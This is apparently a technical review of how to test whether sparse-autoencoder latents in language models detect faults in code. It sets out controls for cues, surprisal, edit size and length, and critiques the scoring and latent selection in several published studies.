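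Because the model processes text from left to right, two versions of a program give identical activations up to the point where they differ. This is easy to overlook when a function uses an undefined name such as `total`. Python looks up the name only when the function is called, so adding `total = 2` between the definition and the call repairs the program, and `add(1, 2)` returns 3. The faulty and repaired programs are identical up to that added line, so the text up to the word `total` can be good evidence of a fault but not proof. It is therefore worth recording the activation both at the name and at the end of the call, when the preceding text shows whether `total` has been defined.

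The cue has to come before the point of measurement as well. Otherwise, even a latent that responds only to "FIXME" will have a cue effect of zero.

A fault's position can matter even when the model has seen all the code it needs. In experiments by Haroon and colleagues, 56% of the faults that models located correctly were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% were in the last quarter. Changing only the order of functions in Java programs lowered accuracy by 83%. These figures describe models' answers, and a latent may be less sensitive to position. Still, the edited line should be at the same place in all four cells, so if a comment adds a line above it in one cell, the others need a neutral comment of the same length.

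### Matching surprise

Surprisal, the standard measure of how unexpected a token is, equals the negative logarithm of the token's probability (*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, 2026). With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit and a token with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of about ten bits.

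The four versions of `add` don't control for surprisal. After `return left +`, a good model assigns high probability to the second parameter, however it is spelt, so the misspelt `rihgt` is likely in the cue-only cell. In the other two edited cells, the name after the plus sign is unlikely because the function never declared it. Surprisal at this position therefore rises with the fault and not with the misspelling, and a latent for improbable tokens in code would produce roughly the same numbers as latent B.

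Real bugs have the same problem to a lesser degree. For fixes that deleted at most two lines, Ray and colleagues found that buggy lines averaged 1.67–1.80 bits more surprisal per token than other lines. That is a medium effect (*d* = 0.56), so the two groups overlap a lot. For fixes that deleted up to 30 lines, the difference was only 0.80–0.84 bits.

An experimenter can tell a fault detector from a surprise detector by testing faulty lines that are unsurprising and correct lines that are surprising. In one bug that Ray and colleagues report, a developer copied a line that used `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The faulty line was unsurprising because the project already contained code like it, and fixing it raised the line's average surprisal by 5.75 bits. In another example, a new line that wrote to a log was correct but surprising, because nothing like it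 had appeared before. A fault detector should fire on the copied line and not on the log line, and a surprise detector should do the reverse.

Their figures average over a whole line and also use the text after each token, which a latent can't respond to. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) used only the preceding text to compare 16,899 single-statement bugs from Java projects with their fixes. Its results suggest that averaging hides much of the difference. Scoring each version by its least likely token put the fix ahead in 68–79% of pairs, depending on the model and on which version was in its training data. Scoring by perplexity, which is based on average surprisal, put the fix ahead in only 44–62%. So the quantity to match is the surprisal of the edited token, or the summed surprisal if the edited word consists of several tokens.

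An experimenter can match it by trying many edits and keeping only those where the faulty and sound versions differ by less than, say, one bit. Another way is to construct a sound program that contains the same unexpected token as the faulty one:

| Expression in `add` | Unexpected minus sign | Fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `left + right` | no | no |
| `left - right` | yes | yes |
| `left - -right` | yes | no |

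The last version, `left - -right`, is correct, if odd, because subtracting `-right` is the same as adding `right`. It is identical to the faulty version, `left - right`, up to the first minus sign, so every latent has the same activation there. A fault detector could reasonably fire at that point, because the function looks wrong. By the end of the line, it should be inactive on `left - -right` but still active on `left - right`. A latent for surprising tokens should instead fire again at the second minus sign.

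Some classes of fault make a useful test because the fix surprises the model more than the bug does. The models that Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested tended to prefer the buggy version when the bug was a wrong unary operator (one that applies to a single value, such as "not"), even if their training data contained only the fix. One model preferred the bug in 18 pairs and the fix in 5. Surprise would not easily explain a latent that fires on such bugs but not on their fixes, although 23 pairs are too few to rely on.

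Tests built from old bugs are also harder to interpret because the model may have seen only one version of the code in training. Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched a training collection and found only the fix for 14% of the pairs and only the bug for 7%. A latent that responds to unfamiliar code could therefore seem to respond to faults. Planting new faults in recently written programs largely avoids this problem.

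### Equal edits, and maximum against mean

An edit may change a latent's activation just because it changes the text. The experimenter can measure this effect with a sham edit, which changes the same part of the code but adds neither the cue nor the fault. For the cue-only version of `add`, the sham edit could rename `right` to `other` in both places. For a wrong operator, an ideal sham edit is an equivalent mutant, which changes the code but not its behavior. In `biggest`, changing `>` to `<` creates a fault and changing `>` to `>=` doesn't, though both edits replace one comparison operator with another. The experimenter must prove that the mutant is equivalent, which is often easy for a six-line function.

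Sham edits should also be similar in type to the real ones. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) notes that renaming a variable does not change a program's grammatical structure, whereas replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop removes and adds many parts of it. Renaming would therefore be too small a change to serve as the sham edit for a fault that restructures a loop.

The fault-only version of `add` has a further weakness, because it introduces the word `total`, which occurs in no other cell. A latent that happened to respond to that word would show a fault effect. A stricter design uses only the two spellings:

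| Parameter | Name in the sum | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `right` | `right` | 3 |
| `rihgt` | `rihgt` | 3 |
| `right` | `rihgt` | NameError |
| `rihgt` | `right` | NameError |

In both the sum and the parameter, each spelling now appears in one sound program and one faulty one, so neither word alone is enough to tell whether the program works. A latent that fires more in the last two rows than in the first two must respond to the mismatch, or to the surprise it causes. However, every faulty version contains the misspelling, so this design complements the original four cells rather than replacing them.

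The method of combining a latent's activations across tokens can also create an effect. Ma and colleagues take the maximum over all tokens in a text, which makes the result less sensitive to length and to repetitions of a cue. A mean would dilute a brief response. If a latent's activation is 5 on one token and 0 on the other 49, its maximum is 5 and its mean is 0.1. Doubling the program's length with tokens that don't activate the latent would halve the mean.

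But a maximum still depends somewhat on length, because more tokens give a latent more chances to fire for unrelated reasons. A latent that fires by accident on 1% of tokens, independently, will fire at least once in 18% of 20-token programs and 87% of 200-token programs. A rare spelling such as `rihgt` may also split into more tokens than `right`. The maximum is a sensible default when the versions have about the same number of tokens. Researchers should take it over a fixed stretch of code and also report the activation at the final token, because the maximum would count a fault detector's brief response to the first minus sign in `left - -right` as a false alarm.

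### New faults, and a check that the test can succeed

A researcher who picks a latent because it fires on undefined names learns little from seeing it fire on more of them. The final test should use types of fault, programming languages and projects that were not used to choose the latent. Each of these can affect the results separately. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 located 59% of misplaced `return` statements in the Python programs of Haroon and colleagues but only 32% of wrong Boolean operators. In Java, it located 42% of the misplaced `return` statements and 71% of the wrong operators. If a latent's responses vary as much as these answers did, a single average over all faults and languages would hide the differences.

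Separating projects also requires searching for copied code. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that some snippets occurred dozens or hundreds of times in the training collection, so two projects with different names may contain the same function.

A latent may fail to fire on a fault for at least three reasons. It may not respond to such faults, the model may not have detected this one, or the measurement may be wrong, for example because the experimenter read the wrong layer. Positive controls help to separate these explanations. The experimenter can check the measurement by running one of the latent's top-activating examples through the same measurement code and confirming that the latent fires. They can check the model by training a simple classifier to separate faulty from sound programs using all the activations at the same layer and token. If the classifier succeeds on new programs while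 the latent doesn't fire, the activations contain the information but the latent doesn't carry it. The classifier must be trained on equal numbers of programs from all four cells, or it may succeed by using the cue.

Haroon and colleagues used a related check, keeping a planted fault only if at least one of their ten models could find it. This removes faults where the written description doesn't settle whether the code is wrong. It also removes faults that are just hard to find, so the measured sensitivity applies only to faults that some model can find.

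With these controls in place, the possible results bear on the five rival readings as follows:

| Result | What it supports |
| --- | --- |
| A large cue effect for a word or spelling, and a fault effect near zero | The token reading |
| A fault effect that disappears when the faulty and sound versions have equal surprisal | The surprise reading |
| High activation in all four cells of an interactive session, and low activation on the same code in a file | The setting reading |
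| A large fault effect for undefined names at equal surprisal, and none for other types of fault | The one-class reading |
| A large fault effect for new types of fault and new languages at equal surprisal, with cue effects near zero | The general reading |
| A large positive interaction, with little activation for the cue or the fault alone | A narrower label, such as "names that are both misspelt and undefined" |
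| A large negative interaction, with high activation for the cue alone and for the fault alone | A mixed label, since the latent responds to either |
| Silence in all four cells, although the classifier finds the fault | The latent doesn't respond to this fault |
| Silence in all four cells, and the classifier fails too | No conclusion about the latent |

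## What have tests with controlled edits found?

The largest study of latents under controlled edits was about reasoning and did not test any bug latents. Ma and colleagues took latents that fire more on written-out reasoning than on other text and tested whether they respond to the reasoning itself or only to words that accompany it. Their theorem shows how a sparse dictionary can keep a cue and lose the varied content beside it.

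### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek families. The reasoning passages came from two collections, one of solutions to hard mathematics problems and one of answers to general questions, and the ordinary text came from The Pile. For each combination of model, layer and collection, they compared 1,000 reasoning passages with 1,000 ordinary ones, each cut to 64 tokens, and generally kept the 100 latents with the largest Cohen's *d*. They ran 22 such configurations, including two that repeated the experiment with other ways of ranking the latents.

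For each latent, they found the tokens on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary passages. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or inserting a short sequence. They compared the latent's activation on the edited and unedited passages and kept the largest effect from any method. They graded effects as large, medium or small by the usual thresholds for *d* (0.8, 0.5 and 0.2), and called a latent context-dependent if its effect was below 0.2.

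Two models at layer 22, both with the mathematics collection, gave very different results:

| Model | Large effect | Medium | Small | Context-dependent | Average *d* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 | 1.41 |

In the larger model, 45 of 100 latents responded to the inserted tokens, the lowest figure among the 14 main configurations, while the smaller model had the highest, at 90 of 100. Of the 1,400 latents selected in those configurations (counting a latent twice if both collections selected it), 44% showed a large effect, 12% a medium one and 18% a small one.

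The older Gemma 2 models responded much less. With the general questions, 43% of their selected latents showed some effect, slightly below the 45–90% range in Ma and colleagues' abstract. In Gemma 2 2B, only one or two latents in 100 showed a large effect. Such latents therefore depend on single words to very different degrees in different models, and there is no reason to expect one figure for bug latents.

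Chance explains very little of this, because with 500 passages on each side the standard error of *d* is about 0.06, and random variation would seldom produce an effect of 0.2 even with eight attempts. A more serious problem is that the edited passages were compared with unedited text. Without a control that put three random tokens in the same places, the test can't rule out that part of the effect came from disturbing the passage. In the Gemma 3 12B configuration above, putting the tokens at the very start gave the largest effect for about 70% of latents, and an odd token there might affect some latents regardless of which token it is.

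A latent can also have a large *d* when the inserted words alone raise its activation only part of the way to the level it reaches on real reasoning. Ma and colleagues report that, in the same Gemma 3 12B configuration, the words bring the mean activation up to about that level, with means of 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning. But a few latents with very high activations dominate those means. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so for a typical latent the inserted words probably accounted for much less than half of the difference between ordinary text and reasoning. In the terms of a crossed test, inserting words compares "cue only" with "neither", which shows that the words have an effect but not that the reasoning has none.

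### Counterexamples from a language model

To test the context-dependent latents, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, passages on which a latent fired and had it guess what pattern the latent responded to. They then had Gemini write texts with that pattern but no reasoning, to see if the latent would still fire. They also had it reword the reasoning passages while keeping the argument, to see if the latent would stop firing.

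A text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if it took the latent above 50% of its highest activation on the reasoning passages. A reworded passage counted as a miss only if the latent stayed below 5% of that value. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop once it had three false alarms and three misses. It then classified the latent as representing reasoning or not.

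None of the 248 latents that Gemini examined in the main configurations met the criteria, and neither did any of the 117 others in Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models.

The cut-off for a miss favours the latent, since a fall from 100 to 10 doesn't count. The number of attempts favours Gemini. A latent that kept firing on 90% of reworded passages would be an excellent detector, but in 50 independent attempts it would still miss three or more about 89% of the time. In ten attempts it would do so only 7% of the time. Ma and colleagues report that three quarters of the latents needed no more than two rounds, which is ten attempts of each sort, so most of them were probably much less reliable than that. (The appendix gives this figure for 153 latents, not 248, and doesn't explain the difference.)

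The study has no positive control, such as a latent already known to track meaning that passes the same test, so the test may be too hard for any latent to pass. A latent like the addition latent in Claude 3 Sonnet would be a good candidate, if an open model has one.

The published counterexamples for 20 latents vary in quality, but some are convincing. One latent fired equally strongly on the "I" in "First, I need to" whether the writer went on to plan a calculation or to wipe a table. Another stopped firing when Gemini reworded a subtraction, although the new version still explained why one has to borrow.

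Other supposed errors depend on what counts as reasoning. One supposed false alarm contains simple practical reasoning. The writer wonders whether the car's tires need air, decides to look up the recommended pressure on the door label, and works out which tire looks low. One supposed miss is a single sentence saying that context helps AI systems interpret what users want. It contains no reasoning steps, so a reasoning detector would be correct not to activate.

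### From reasoning to code

Counterexamples are easier to check in code than in reasoning, because code can be run. If a language model writes a function that is supposed to be correct but look suspicious, or faulty but look clean, the experimenter can run it against a set of tests instead of relying on the model's own label. The tests still have to reflect what the function is meant to do, but a failed test gives a clear reason to call it faulty.

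For code, the procedure would have to insert the three words into comments, strings or variable names. Loose words in the middle of a Python function would usually break it, creating the fault that the edit was supposed to leave out.

The percentages don't apply to bug latents. Ma and colleagues chose their latents by comparing reasoning with general web text, which differs from it in subject, vocabulary and style. Researchers who look for bug latents by comparing each faulty function with its own repaired version start with far fewer differences. The latents Ma and colleagues chose also depended heavily on which collection of reasoning text they used. In the Gemma 3 models, the two collections shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 latents at any layer, which is hard to explain if those latents respond to reasoning in general.

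Ma and colleagues note that their result covers only single latents selected by a difference in activation. A latent could still respond to both a cue and the reasoning, and information about reasoning could be spread over many latents or stored in a way that no single latent captures. The same could be true of bugs. A latent that responds partly to "FIXME" and partly to the fault would fail a strict test but still carry some information about whether the code works.

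### Faulty functions and their repairs

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used pairs of Java functions, one buggy and one repaired. The pairs covered 488 real bugs from the Defects4J collection, 90 from recent GitHub projects, and 162 planted in solutions to HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. They ran both versions of each function through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B and recorded the latents of published dictionaries.

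To choose latents, they calculated a score for each latent *j* over *N* training pairs:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|z_j(\text{buggy}_i) - z_j(\text{patched}_i)\right|$$

Here $z_j$ is the latent's activation. A random forest, which is a classifier that combines many decision trees, took the highest-scoring latents as inputs and labeled each function as buggy or patched.

The best F1 scores were 0.89 on the GitHub bugs, 0.76 on Defects4J and 0.67 on HumanEval. These classifiers did better than language models the team had trained for the task. This is evidence for real fault detection, since the two versions of a function share their purpose and most of their names and comments.

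The scores are less impressive than they look. The GitHub test set has only 36 functions (a fifth of 180), so an F1 of 0.89 means about four mistakes. Half of all the functions are buggy, so calling every function buggy would give an F1 of 0.67. The best score on HumanEval, where the bugs were planted and the edits are closest to a controlled experiment, is also 0.67.

The formula also ignores the direction of the change. Suppose one latent rises by 2 in half of the buggy versions and falls by 2 in the other half, while another rises by 1 in all of them. The first scores 2 and the second scores 1, although only the second could be a bug detector. A latent for `if` statements could score highly because repairs often add or remove them. The random forest might then learn that repaired functions tend to contain more checks, which reflects how programmers repair code but is little help in judging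 whether a particular function is faulty.

An example from Melo and colleagues shows why it is hard to tell whether a latent responds to a fault or to surface cues. A Java function builds a database address and adds a slash even when no database name follows. A latent in GPT-2 Small is more active around the operations that join the parts of the address. The repaired function joins the same parts and only moves the slash, so a latent for building addresses would be active there in both versions. Their other printed example is a latent from layer 0 of Gemma 2B, where each token has been through only one layer of the model. That leaves little opportunity to compare what the code does with what its author intended.

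Shan and colleagues use vulnerability labels to train their dictionary. They report that it raises the ratio of vulnerability signal to noise by up to 12.7 times, and that what it learns transfers across 13 programming languages. Shared cues could explain part of this transfer, as with their results on unfamiliar data, because programmers write "FIXME" the same way in every language.

### Edits that change what a variable does

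The closest experiment to a crossed test on code is in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026), which used a list of eleven variable roles from the psychology of programming. For example, a "stepper" takes a predictable series of values, a "gatherer" builds up a total, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far. In a loop that finds the largest number, the variable `best` is a most-wanted holder, but if the comparison `if n > best` is deleted, `best` holds the latest number instead. In a function called `biggest`, that edit would also be a fault, so a latent that responds to changes of role could in principle help detect some bugs.

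The team made 1,698 edits of this sort, each of which removed a variable's role. They asked whether a score taken from the model was higher for the original code than for the edited code. Guessing gives 50%. They did this for five models with public dictionaries, at four layers each:

| Source of the score | Original ranked above edited version |
| --- | --- |
| One latent | 62–71% |
| 64 latents together | 72–75% |
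| The dictionary's whole reconstruction | 74–78% |
| The model's full activations | 81–88% |
| Sequences of characters in the code, without a language model | 75% |

The ranges run from the worst model to the best. Every score except the single latent's comes from a simple classifier trained to recognise the role.

Single latents do respond to what the code does, since they beat guessing in every model. But counting short sequences of characters works better than any single latent, so the edits leave traces in the text that can be detected without understanding the variable. The comparison somewhat favours the character method, which can use up to 30,000 features. Even so, a score of 70% on edited pairs isn't enough to establish that a latent tracks behaviour.

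The full activations do best, so the models hold information about what variables do that no single latent captures, and some of it is missing even from the whole reconstruction. Ma and colleagues could not rule out this possibility for reasoning. If the same is true of faults, a search for one bug latent could fail in a model that represents faults quite well.

The scores of the classifiers on the full activations usually fell after the edits, but at the thresholds chosen in advance, the classifiers still assigned the old role to 68–71% of the edited variables. A bug latent could likewise fire slightly less after a repair but still fire. It would do well in a test that compares buggy code with its repaired version, but it would be useless for flagging bugs because it would flag the repaired code too.

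Vasson and colleagues also tested a surface cue, the variable's name. For each role, they took 100 pairs of variables, one with the role and one without it, and gave the variables neutral names while leaving the rest of the code alone. They measured how often a variable with the role scored above one without it. For single latents, this figure was 69–76% after renaming, a change of less than one percentage point in every model. A method that used only the names fell from 60% to 49%, which is no better than guessing.

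This is the best evidence so far that single latents can depend on more than a name in code. But comments and all other names stayed in place, so the latents may have relied on those. The team also renamed both variables in each pair. If renaming lowered a latent's activation equally on both, their order would stay the same and the measure would show no effect. Measuring the name's effect requires comparing the latent's activation on the same variable before and after renaming.

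Classifiers on the full activations recognised far more of the edits at the end of the statement (79–92%) than at the variable's own name (50–59%). The name often comes before the code that determines the variable's role. This supports measuring a bug latent after the faulty name as well as at it.

Some of the selected latents have a broader meaning than the role they were chosen for. One latent in Gemma 3 4B, chosen for most-wanted holders, is described as "highest or lowest extremes" on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. It fires on code that keeps the smallest number in a list, and also on an advertisement for the lowest fares. A latent chosen for bugs could similarly respond to anything going wrong, in code or elsewhere.

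Language models reviewed the edits by reading the code, but nobody ran the programs. A study of faults could avoid this weakness.

None of these studies ran a crossed test on a bug latent. Melo and colleagues compared faulty and repaired code but did not vary the cues separately. Vasson and colleagues changed behaviour and names in separate experiments and did not study faults. The materials for a crossed test already exist. HumanEval supplies tests for its exercises, and adding the same misleading comment to copies of both versions of the 162 functions would produce 648 programs, 162 for each combination of faulty or repaired code with or without the comment.

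## How do selection and scoring inflate claims of code understanding?

Published claims about bug latents usually rest on a score, not on a crossed test. The score may be high because of the mix of programs in the test set, or because researchers searched very many latents and reported the best one. Readers can often check for both with simple arithmetic.

### A constant answer that scores 0.82

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) looks for latents in Gemma 2 2B that predict whether the model's own code will be right. The model solves 29.9% of the problems, which come from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with tests. The best latent for incorrect code has an F1 of 0.821, and Tahimic and Cheng conclude that it predicts errors reliably.

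Compare this with a rule that calls every solution incorrect. Since 70.1% of solutions fail, the rule has a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.701 \times 1}{0.701 + 1} = 0.824$$

The rule uses no information about any problem or program, and it scores slightly higher than the latent. The latent's precision is 0.703 and its recall is 0.985. On 1,000 problems with the same pass rate, that means roughly:

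| | Solution fails | Solution passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent predicts an error | 690 | 292 |
| Latent predicts no error | 11 | 7 |

The latent predicts an error on about 98% of the problems, including 292 of the 299 that the model solves. Its Matthews correlation coefficient is about 0.03, barely above the 0 expected from guessing.

When most cases are positive and the signal is weak, a threshold tuned for F1 will flag nearly everything. F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged failures, divided by the sum of flagged solutions and actual failures. Flagging one more solution, with probability *p* of failing, adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 whenever *p* is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.82, flagging any solution with more than a 41% chance of failing therefore raises F1 on average. A weak signal rarely lowers the chance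 of failure from 70% to below 41%.

The other two scores are slightly better than always giving the same answer. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, Gemma passes 38.4% of the problems, so always answering "incorrect" scores 0.762. The latent scores 0.772. A second latent, chosen for correct code, scores 0.504, compared with 0.460 for always answering "correct".

AUROC is more informative than F1 here because it doesn't depend on the pass rate or on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure activates the latent more than a randomly chosen success does. Guessing gives 0.5, and these latents reach about 0.6. If activations followed normal distributions with equal spread, that would correspond to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.36. The latents carry some information, but much less than an F1 of 0.82 suggests.

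Tahimic and Cheng propose using such a latent to alert developers to errors, but it flags 98% of programs, so it doesn't help a developer decide which ones to check. They also tried steering the model towards correct code, which fixed 4.04% of wrong solutions and broke 14.66% of right ones. At this pass rate, that is 28 solutions fixed and 44 broken per 1,000 problems. They suggest steering only when the latent predicts an error, but at the reported threshold this would still steer the model on nearly all the problems it already solves.

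### Before there is any code

Tahimic and Cheng read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, so the latent can't be responding to a fault in that code. It could be responding to the difficulty of the problem, or to anything else in the prompt that correlates with failure.

If a model writes ten programs from the same prompt by random sampling, the activation at the last prompt token is the same for all ten. If six pass and four fail, a latent at that token can at most predict the share of failures, not which four programs fail. A model may plan some of its code in advance, so the latent could in principle reflect a flaw in the plan.

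*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) shows that a simple classifier can predict whether a model's first attempt will pass its tests from the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model has written any code. Its AUROC averaged 0.881 over 50 random splits. A classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt reached 0.657. The study also includes a classifier trained on hidden states with the effect of prompt length removed, because a classifier trained on the unmodified states might just be detecting length.

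The figure for length is a useful baseline for the Gemma latents, although the models and problems may differ. A latent with an AUROC of 0.6 might do no better than the question's word count. Even a classifier at 0.881 predicts success on a task, which helps in deciding when to trust a model but is a different ability from finding a bug in code.

*CodeCircuit* (2026) instead analyses the program after the model has written it. It uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate part of a layer, to trace how the model's internal features influence one another on each line. Within a given model, the structure of these traces correlates with whether the code is correct. This method could at least respond to a fault, but it could also respond to difficulty, because hard problems lead to longer and stranger programs as well as wrong ones.

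An experimenter can separate difficulty from correctness by comparing a latent's activation at the end of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. Because the prompt is identical, a latent that responds only to the problem's difficulty should activate about equally on both.

### The best of 425,984 latents

Choosing the best latent from a large pool can also inflate its score. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and with a public dictionary of 16,384 latents for each layer, there are 425,984 candidates before any filtering. Tahimic and Cheng ranked latents by a *t* statistic, the difference between the mean activations on failures and successes divided by the standard error of that difference. A single uninformative latent would reach a *t* of 5 about once in 3.5 million tries, but a high value is much less surprising when the search covers hundreds of thousands of latents.

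Suppose that no latent is related to correctness and that their *t* values are independent and standard normal. The middle column gives the *t* value that an average of one latent will exceed, and the last column gives the *t* value that at least one latent will exceed with a probability of about 5%.

| Latents tested | Level exceeded by one latent on average | Level with a 5% risk of a false find |
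| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 425,984 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

The two latents that Tahimic and Cheng selected have *t* values of 5.09 and 5.68. With all 425,984 candidates, the chance that at least one useless latent reaches 5.09 is about 7%, and for 5.68 it is about 0.3%. So the lower value just misses the usual standard and the higher one meets it. (They searched for latents in both directions, for correct and for incorrect code, which raises the cutoff to about 5.3.)

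These assumptions are rough and err in different directions. The last token of the prompt is probably the same in every problem, so most latents are likely inactive there every time and were never real candidates. Latents in neighbouring layers also tend to carry similar information, which further reduces the effective number of candidates. If that number is nearer 10,000, both latents are well above the cutoff.

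A sparse latent's *t* value may not follow a normal distribution. For example, suppose 350 of 500 problems are failures, and a latent fires with equal strength on 26 problems, all of them failures. Welch's *t*-test, which doesn't assume equal spread in the two groups, gives this latent a *t* of 5.3. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a value that high is below one in ten million. But because 70% of the problems are failures, 26 problems drawn at random will all be failures about once in 14,000 draws. Among many thousands of such latents, a few could look highly significant by luck.

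A permutation test avoids most of these assumptions. The experimenter shuffles the "pass" and "fail" labels, repeats the whole search, records the largest *t*, and does this a thousand times. If the real search found a larger *t* than 95% of the searches with shuffled labels, luck is an unlikely explanation, however sparse or similar the latents are.

Even then, a significant relation isn't necessarily strong. With the same 500 problems, a *t* of 5.09 corresponds to a *d* of 0.50, and a *t* of 4.6, about what the best of 425,984 useless latents would reach, corresponds to 0.45. On new problems, the useless latent's *d* would fall to around zero. A real latent's *d* usually falls too, because latents are more likely to be selected when their *d* is too high in the first sample. An unbiased estimate therefore requires problems that weren't used in the search.

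### Choosing the layer and the settings

Researchers also choose among layers, prompts and ways of reading the activations. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) is a helpful case because it states its baselines, which include random choice and several measures of the model's confidence. Its method, which reads a direction for correctness from a model's hidden states, beat the best baseline on the HumanEval exercises by 8.7 to 26.2 percentage points.

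Those gains come from settings chosen on separate validation data. The same results list a "best" score for each model, presumably from the setting that scored highest on the test. For Qwen, with the direction fitted on MBPP+ problems, the validated score is 39.6% and the "best" score is 65.6%. Across four models and three fitting sets, the gap ranges from 2.2 to 26 points. A paper that reported only the "best" scores could double its apparent gain, or more, without any change in what the model represents.

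*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) deliberately varied the settings. With Mistral, five versions of one method scored between 30.5% and 64.0% on data like that used to fit it, and between 25.3% and 59.3% on MBPP+, which was new to the method. A single score from such a method is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports how many versions the researchers tried.

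### Controlling false discoveries

Researchers who select a set of latents can limit the share of false finds in it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. The copies correlate with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but they carry no information about the label that the originals don't.

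The experiment concerned sentiment in film reviews. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and recorded them on 4,096 sentences. A classifier then learned to predict sentiment from the latents and their copies together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gave to latent *j* and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight of the copy, the comparison is

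$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A useless latent is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so its $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many useless latents have large positive ones. The method keeps all latents with $W_j$ at or above the lowest threshold *t* for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number with } W_j \ge t} \le 0.1$$

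The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. For the ratio to stay within 0.1, at most 11 latents can have had values of −0.158 or lower. On average over repeated experiments, no more than 10% of the selected latents should be false finds, or about 13 of the 129.

That guarantee depends on the copies having the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which includes negative values, but many latents are never negative and are exactly zero most of the time. One of the top latents, for example, fired on only 5% of sentences. Starting with the most active latents also discards those that rarely fire, which would probably include a latent for an unusual class of fault.

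Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the 512 latents carry no signal about sentiment, which doesn't follow. A latent can fail the threshold because its effect is small, or because another latent carries the same information and gets most of the weight.

For bug latents, the larger problem is that knockoffs remove only associations that arise by chance. A latent for "FIXME" does predict faults in ordinary code, so a good procedure should keep it. Enkhbayar presents the method as a way to separate genuine computation from spurious correlation, but "spurious" can mean either an accident of the sample, which more data will remove, or a real link between a cue and a fault, which more data from the same source will confirm.

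### Longer functions and larger counts

Length is one such link, and it may explain much of what *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) reports about how a model recognises vulnerable code. The study tested Gemma 2 2B on 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions in C and C++. It looked mainly at neurons and at attention heads, which move information between tokens, rather than at SAE latents, but the same scoring problem would arise with latents.

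Their first result is that vulnerable functions averaged 25,000 to 220,000 active units per layer, while safe ones averaged 5,000 to 15,000. The paper defines this number as the count of nonzero entries in a hidden vector. In this model, the vector for one token has only 2,304 entries, so the reported figures must add up something over many tokens. Any such total grows with the length of the function.

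The total could refer to a transcoder's latents, since the software Al Atiiq and colleagues used works with transcoders. If about 50 latents were active on each token, the figures for safe code would correspond to functions of 100 to 300 tokens and those for vulnerable code to functions of 500 to 4,400 tokens, both ordinary lengths. A difference in length could then produce the whole gap, even if the model processed each token the same way in vulnerable and safe code.

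Al Atiiq and colleagues matched the number of vulnerable and safe functions, but they don't report matching the functions' lengths or dividing the counts by the number of tokens. Their other measure of activity, the norm of the residual-stream vector, showed no general difference between the groups in layers 4 to 23. This would be expected if function length explains the counts, though the two measures needn't agree even if it doesn't. The clearest difference in norm was in layer 2 (*d* = 1.76), where the model has done little more than process individual tokens and their neighbours.

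The paper's main claim is that the model relies on "safety detectors", attention heads that respond to safe patterns such as bounds checks. On this account, the model calls code vulnerable when these heads find nothing. The evidence is a score for each head:

$$I = (m_{\text{vul}} - m_{\text{safe}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(H_{\text{safe}} - H_{\text{vul}})$$

Here *m* is the average of the head's largest attention weight, and *H* is the entropy of its attention, which is higher when the head spreads its attention over more tokens. A negative score means the head focuses more sharply on safe code. All five top heads had negative scores, from −0.41 to −0.49.

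Length affects both terms. A head that spreads its attention evenly over *n* tokens, regardless of their content, has a largest weight of 1/*n* and an entropy of ln *n*. If vulnerable functions are *r* times as long as safe ones, the entropy term is −½ ln *r*, and the weight term is slightly negative too. A length ratio of about 2.3 is enough for a score of −0.41, and 2.7 for −0.49, so this head could qualify as a safety detector. Real heads don't attend evenly, and the top-ranked one shows sharp peaks on particular tokens in the safe examples, but the scores alone can't distinguish a response to the code's content from an effect of length.

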